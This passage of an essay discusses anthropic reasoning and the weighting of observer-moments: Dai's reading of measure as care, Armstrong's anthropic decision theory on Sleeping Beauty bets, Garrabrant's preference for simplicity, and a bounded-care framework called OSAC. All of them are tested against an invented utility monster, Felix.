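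Decision theory allows this reading because it uses only the product of each probability and its utility, so we can move a factor from one to the other without changing any choice. The drawback, as Dai admits, is that a hard question about probability becomes a hard question about values, which may never be answered. In 2022, *what does probability really mean* suggested that many people on the same forum preferred this reading, but expressed reservations about it.

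Dai raised the same question about observer-moments in a 2011 comment on Christiano's version of UDASSA. He asked whether the universal distribution measures how much each moment exists or how much you care about it, and said he was still going back and forth.

He also pointed out that UDASSA doesn't give the chance of becoming a particular person. Suppose a machine copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. Three people will then remember being you. You might put your chance of ending up as the original at 1/2, because you had even odds at the first copying and the second didn't involve the original, or at 1/3, because there are three people at the end. UDASSA can't be used to decide between these answers, because it gives weights to moments and doesn't link today's moments to tomorrow's.

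If the weights measure care, they needn't follow simplicity exactly. Many people on the forum believed that human values are too complex for any short formula to capture, and Dai saw no reason for the measure of care to be an exception. He applied this to the mind that must choose between a thinner computer and a coin toss for its life, which are equally bad under UDASSA. Someone who treats measure as a rough guide to care can choose the thinner computer without inconsistency.

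The same freedom lets us reject the weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for Felix. Ignoring that number would be a mistake about the world if it measured the degree to which Felix exists. When we treat it as a proposal about how much to care, we can examine what it implies before accepting it. It implies caring about Felix 2³¹⁷ times as much as about everyone alive, which hardly anyone does.

A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if there is no fact about which worlds are real, you shouldn't care only about the worlds where everything turns out as you wish. Dai answered that you presumably do care about other worlds and want to make them better. He then asked whether someone with conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real would start spending their money on lottery tickets. Suppose a one-dollar ticket pays a million dollars in worlds that get a ten-millionth of your care. The ticket is then worth ten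 cents to you, but it would be worth half a million dollars if you gave those worlds half your care. People who wouldn't buy the ticket, even after the proof, already seem to care more about orderly worlds.

That is fairly good evidence about how people weight worlds, but not about how they weight the people within one world. Someone can refuse the ticket and still think that Alice and Bob matter equally, whichever of them has the shorter description. Our ordinary behaviour suggests equal weights, since we don't treat patients differently according to how many bits it takes to locate them.

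### A cap on how much anyone can count

In the 2013 discussion of Felix, Dai also suggested that the universal distribution might only set an upper limit on how much you can value someone, rather than determine how much you should. He hadn't had time to work this idea out.

If the measures in the invented example are upper limits, all of the following weights are permissible:

| How you use the limits | Weight of a human moment | Weight of Felix | Felix compared with everyone alive |
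|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the maximum | 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2³¹⁷ times as much |
| Treat Felix as one more person | 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ | about 1 in 8.6 billion |
| Ignore Felix | 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ | 0 | nothing |

Felix is a utility monster only in the top row. The limit prevents you from giving a human moment a weight above 2⁻⁴⁵⁰, but it doesn't require you to give Felix the maximum weight it allows.

Dai suggested a reason for such a limit the following year, in a comment on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* by Benya (2014). A brain contains a finite amount of information, so nobody can distribute care over all possible worlds in a way that is too different from a universal distribution. This is the property that Finney found decisive, applied to care. If your rule for distributing care is computable, takes *k* bits to write down, and gives observer-moment *x* a share *c*(*x*) of a finite total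 of 1, then

*c*(*x*) ≤ about 2ᵏ × *m*(*x*)

The factor of 2ᵏ makes this limit much looser than the one in the table. Suppose a 400-bit rule divides all your care equally among the human moments of the present century. If the population stays at about eight billion, there are roughly 2⁶⁸ such moments, and each gets a share of 2⁻⁶⁸. The limit for each is 2⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁵⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, so the rule is well within it, even though it gives nothing to Felix. But a fanatic could also give Felix everything, since the limit for Felix is 2³⁰⁰ and a person's total care is only 1. The argument from finite brains is therefore consistent with humane weights but gives no reason to prefer them.

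Dai drew a similar conclusion in the same comment. He thought the universal distribution might turn out to be a distraction, and that some other distribution of care was just as plausible. He expected progress to require a better understanding of what it means for a person to have certain values, or for some values to be the right ones.

The idea of a limit also removes the conflict between UDASSA and our apparent reluctance to value identical copies in proportion to their number, which Dai had discussed in an earlier post. Making 1,023 exact copies of Alice raises her limit by a factor of 1,024, but we can still value her as we did before. Likewise, running Felix on a computer the size of a large building raises Felix's limit to the combined measure of mankind, but we don't have to value Felix any more than before.

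Under the stricter limit, losing copies or thickness eventually matters. If you value Alice at a thousandth of her limit, her computer's thickness can be halved nine times without affecting her weight. The tenth halving lowers the limit below that weight, so you have to care about her less.

The proposal doesn't determine how much a copy should count either, because Dai's observation about copies is compatible with many rules. If extra copies added nothing, they would be a poor reason to serve Felix. But this would create a serious problem in an infinite universe where chance has produced exact copies of everyone, because relieving one copy's pain would achieve nothing as long as another copy was still suffering.

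### Betting without anthropic probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) drops anthropic probabilities altogether. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If it landed tails, they make her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Whenever she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

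As in Incubator, SIA gives tails, the result with two awakenings, a probability of 2/3, and SSA alone gives it 1/2. Armstrong leaves this disagreement open and asks what Beauty would want on Sunday, when nobody disputes that the coin is fair. He assumes that she can commit her later selves to a policy. They can't tell the days apart, so they will both buy or both refuse.

Suppose the coupon costs *x* pounds. If Beauty is a total utilitarian, she adds up the gains of everyone who wakes, and the policy of buying is worth

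½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

She therefore buys below 67 pence. If she averages over her own awakenings, the two gains after tails count as one, and the policy is worth

½ × (1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = ½ − *x*

She now buys only if the price is below 50 pence. The total utilitarian bets as if she believed in SIA and the average utilitarian as if she believed in SSA, though neither has worked out the chance that today is Monday.

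The average utilitarian's price also depends on whom she includes in the average. If she counts *n* other people, whose welfare the bet doesn't affect, she is indifferent at a price of 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*):

| Other people in the average | Highest price she will pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50p |
| 1 | about 57p |
| 10 | about 65p |
| 100 | about 66p |

As the number grows, she behaves more and more like a believer in SIA. Armstrong compares this with choosing a reference class for SSA, where a wider class also changes the answer. So the question of which observers you might be becomes a question of whose welfare to average.

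Selfishness doesn't determine a price either, because there are two ways to be selfish. Suppose one awakening is called Beauty and the other Snow White, and after heads only one of them wakes, each with equal probability. If Beauty cares only about this particular awakening, she ignores the loss when Snow White wakes alone. Buying at price *x* is then worth ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x*, so she pays up to 67 pence. If she identifies with whoever wakes alone, she counts the loss in both cases and pays only up to 50 pence.

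A person's anthropic probabilities can't be read off her bets, because the bets may equally reflect that she cares more about some of her selves than others. Suppose Beauty cares nine times as much about her Tuesday self as about her Monday self, and can buy a £1 bet on tails for *x* pounds. After tails she counts ten units of benefit for each pound of gain, so buying is worth ½ × 10(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*, and she pays up to 10/11 of a pound. These odds come from her favouring her Tuesday self, though an onlooker might conclude that she gives tails a 91% chance. She therefore can't use the odds to justify favouring that self.

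The argument about Felix may be circular in the same way. If the chance of being a given observer just reflects how much we already care about that observer, it can't also be the reason we should care that much. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to establish the chances independently of anyone's values, and Armstrong doubts that this is possible when people disagree about how to count copies.

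In an online discussion, a critic objected that Armstrong's theory doesn't calculate the expected utility of being each person, so its choices don't necessarily maximise anything that should be called expected utility. Armstrong answered that "selfish" and "altruistic" describe real utility functions, and that he uses the theory to find the rule that someone with a given utility function would, before the universe began, have wanted agents to follow. The critic seems to assume that we already have the correct probability of being each person, which Armstrong disputes.

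A total utilitarian who follows Armstrong's theory counts the Felix in our world as one more individual, and she can ignore the direct program because no policy changes what it prints. With equal stakes, she would not sacrifice eight billion people for the local Felix. Nor would an average utilitarian, provided the sacrifice doesn't change who exists. However, someone whose utility function already gave the local Felix more weight than mankind would make the sacrifice under Armstrong's theory, because the theory works out the consequences of an ethical view without correcting it.

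The equal weights also cause a problem when populations are infinite. Armstrong says his theory still works if utilities are bounded or there are only finitely many options. But a total utilitarian's utility isn't bounded, since each extra happy person adds to it. A reader asked about a universe with infinitely many civilisations, where comparing total utilities seems to mean comparing infinity with infinity. Armstrong replied that he didn't know how to deal with infinite ethics and hadn't designed the theory for it.

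### Simplicity as a preference

Scott Garrabrant keeps the simplicity weights but gives up the idea that some worlds exist more than others. In his 2014 dialogue, one speaker describes creatures that have evolved in a computer simulation with very simple rules and may soon destroy themselves. The listener hopes they survive. He still hopes so after hearing that nobody will ever learn the outcome, and then that nobody will run the simulation at all, because he cares about what the rules would lead to. But he cares much less when he hears that the rules are actually millions of bits long, because he finds it more beautiful when a complex world comes from simple beginnings.

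The listener gives simple worlds more weight when he decides what to do, without needing to believe that they are more likely. He therefore prepares for the sun to rise and for coins to land as usual, like anyone else. His only defence of the weights is his speech about beauty.

Felix keeps his advantage under this view. The direct program is about as simple as a world with a wish in it can be, so it keeps its weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2⁻³⁰⁰ for our world. The listener would have to say openly that he cares more about Felix than about mankind. He doesn't act on this because he can change our world much more easily than Felix's, which is the same reply Dai gives about the local copy. Garrabrant doesn't discuss how to weight people within a world, so his view doesn't settle whether a local Felix with a short description should count for more than his neighbours.

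Several readers complained that the view was unfair to people born in complicated worlds. Garrabrant answered that this charge assumes a fair way of measuring infinite collections of worlds, and that there isn't one. If you say that people whose world takes 20 fewer bits to describe are a million times as important, you are comparing two infinite groups, not preferring one person to a million others, and no fact determines which group is larger.

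He also argued that his weights are the nearest thing to equal treatment. They come from giving the same weight to every possible infinite tape of bits, and simple worlds get more weight only because more tapes begin with their programs. Dai had suggested in the same discussion that some people might find it easier to accept that simple worlds have more copies than to accept that their inhabitants matter more.

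This defence is strongest when nobody can count the people concerned. It doesn't justify favouring a local Felix over Alice in the same laboratory, because we can count one of each. Favouring Felix there would mean counting tapes instead of individuals, and it isn't clear why a fair-minded person would do that.

Another reader asked where such preferences could have come from, since evolution adapted monkeys, fish and bacteria to one environment, not to a mixture of all possible ones. Garrabrant replied that his preferences about distant worlds don't affect how he acts in this one, so evolution would not have removed them. That may be right, but it also means our behaviour doesn't show that we have them.

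Benya pointed out a stranger consequence. If all possible experiences exist, orderly experiences like ours occur in simple worlds, but also in complicated worlds that have only looked simple so far, and there are many more kinds of complicated world. Someone who shares Garrabrant's values should still act as if the world were simple, because that is the case he cares about. But he has to accept that most people who reason this way, each as real as he is, are wrong about their worlds.

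Kokotajlo, commenting on the same post, thought that a theory shouldn't get credit for fitting ordinary life if we chose our values to make it fit. He imagined someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter, in a universe so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere. Infinitely many copies of this person live near such a teapot. He can say that those copies are the ones he cares about, and his belief will guide him well. Garrabrant accepted that there was no objective difference between this case and his own, but he compared it with killing, which he takes to be really wrong from his point of view, whatever anyone else values.

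Kokotajlo then described an experiment whose outcome depends on which standard of simplicity is right. People whose standard lost wouldn't have to admit a mistake, because they could say that they had turned out to live in a more complicated world than the ones they cared about, and had never predicted otherwise. He also doubted that people really value simplicity, and thought they would gladly go back to valuing every world equally if someone proved that an objective measure existed. Garrabrant said that he would replace his subjective weights with the objective ones rather than apply both, which at least avoids counting the measure twice.

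### Many kinds of care with a limit on each

The 2026 essay on UDASSA agrees with Garrabrant that weights express care, but puts less value on mathematical simplicity. It finds it about as compelling to rank worlds by how dramatic they are, giving half of one's care to the most dramatic world, a quarter to the next, and so on. Felix, with its one or two wishes, would presumably rank very low.

He calls his alternative Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which opens the series, he says that most of what he has to say isn't new, and credits Dai, Christiano and Garrabrant among others. Instead of choosing one measure, he divides his care among many. Each part of his care has a weight *W* and its own way of distributing importance over worlds and moments, and the score *S* that it gives to an outcome always lies between 0 and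 1:

*V* = *W*₁*S*₁ + *W*₂*S*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*S*ₙ

Suppose 2% of your care is spread over all points of space and time in our universe, with later times counting slightly less. Filling the universe with joy earns the full 2%. If astronomers discover a hundred times as many stars, filling the universe with joy is still worth 2%, not 200%.

The essay's main example is close to the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories, A and B, seem equally good, and both imply a million worlds with different values of a physical constant. According to A, all of these worlds can support life. According to B, only one can, but the theory doesn't specify which. By SIA, A is a million times more likely. The writer instead divides his care among six parts. The weights below take the largest as 100:

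| What this part of his care covers | Weight | Amount he can affect |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds under either theory | 100 | 50 |
| All worlds if A is true | 10 | 10 |
| All worlds if B is true | 10 | almost 0 |
| Worlds with intelligent life under either theory | 50 | 50 |
| Worlds with intelligent life if A is true | 5 | 5 |
| Worlds with intelligent life if B is true | 5 | 5 |

Counting what similar deciders in other worlds can do, he can affect 120 units, 5 of which depend on B, so he bets as if B had a probability of about 4.2%. The extra inhabitants give A an advantage but can't overwhelm the care he reserves for B.

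The limits should restrain Felix in the same way. The writer puts only about 0.1% of his care on worlds weighted by mathematical simplicity. Suppose this part also uses UDASSA's weights for moments, and that another 1% of his care goes to people on Earth. Sacrificing mankind would gain at most the whole 0.1%, if it satisfied Felix completely, and would lose the whole 1%. The loss would be ten times the gain, even if Felix's program were only half as long.

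But that result depends on the invented figure of 1%. With 0.01% for people on Earth, Felix would win by ten to one. The writer says he would choose the survival of life on Earth over a one-in-a-million chance of mankind conquering the universe. This suggests that Earth gets more than about a millionth of the care that a conquered universe would satisfy, but a part with a millionth of the total would still lose to Felix's 0.1% by a thousand to one. The limits rule out a victory by 2³¹⁷ to 1, but whether Felix wins at all depends on the chosen weights.

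A limit on a part's weight doesn't limit its influence on a given decision either. The writer gives about 99.9% of his care to what he calls mystical distributions, which favour the most dramatic worlds, the best ones, or those where the truth is easiest to know. He reasons that someone who lives among such orderly physical laws can do little to help those worlds and has little idea how. He roughly estimates that about 99% of his influence therefore comes from the remaining 0.1% of his care. A part with a small weight can decide a choice if the other parts have almost nothing at stake in it. Mankind is therefore safe from Felix only if our loss would make a noticeable difference under some part with a reasonable weight.

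The limits may be unnecessary in the ordinary version of the case, because Dai's reply about the local copy still applies within the part that favours simplicity. They matter when we can affect a being of enormous weight, as builders could.

A reader of the essay questioned how much the argument depends on bounded utilities. He noted that you can treat weights as care without any limits, and that you could also decide directly that some troublesome group of observers doesn't matter much. He asked whether the framework would fail for someone who cares only about the total good across all worlds, with no separate parts. The writer agreed that the bounds were crucial. Treating weights as care therefore isn't enough to prevent a takeover, since a person can care without limit about something absurd.

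Scoring each part between 0 and 1 also brings back some of the oddities of averaging. Suppose one part of your care covers all living beings, and another civilisation fills its worlds with suffering. If we fill our worlds with contented people, we improve the average without helping any of the victims. The writer concludes that people who care only about reducing suffering should want humanity to spread, if we would cause sufficiently less suffering than the average civilisation. He calls this the framework's weirdest conclusion and the one he is least comfortable with.

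He deals with obelisks by saying he doesn't care about them. This is consistent, and probably what most people would say, but it shows how easily someone using the framework can reach whatever verdict they want. He worries about this too, and proposes that several people apply the framework to new problems to see whether they agree. One reader expected them to disagree substantially, because they would have different intuitions about what matters.

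### Equal weights

If the weights are a matter of choice, the simplest way to stop Felix is to choose equal ones. Alice might count everyone the same, while Bob, who loves simple things, might give Felix more weight than mankind. At least one of them would be mistaken if weights measured existence, but if weights measure care, each is correctly following their own values, and Alice can't prove Bob wrong by pointing to a fact about Felix. To call his weights unfair, she needs a moral principle of equal standing. Freely chosen weights don't supply one, and the veil of ignorance argument reaches one by assuming equal chances.

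Equal weights work well as long as an act affects finitely many people. Even in an infinite world, only the changes the act makes matter, so sacrificing eight billion people's interests for one Felix is plainly bad, and there is no need to calculate a total for the universe.

The difficulty returns if your choice is correlated with those of similar deciders in infinitely many worlds. If every world loses eight billion units to gain one, we can still compare the loss and gain world by world. But most choices help in some worlds and hurt in others. When you take an umbrella, infinitely many of your counterparts stay dry and infinitely many carry it needlessly. With equal weights, whether taking the umbrella was a good idea depends on the order in which you count your counterparts.
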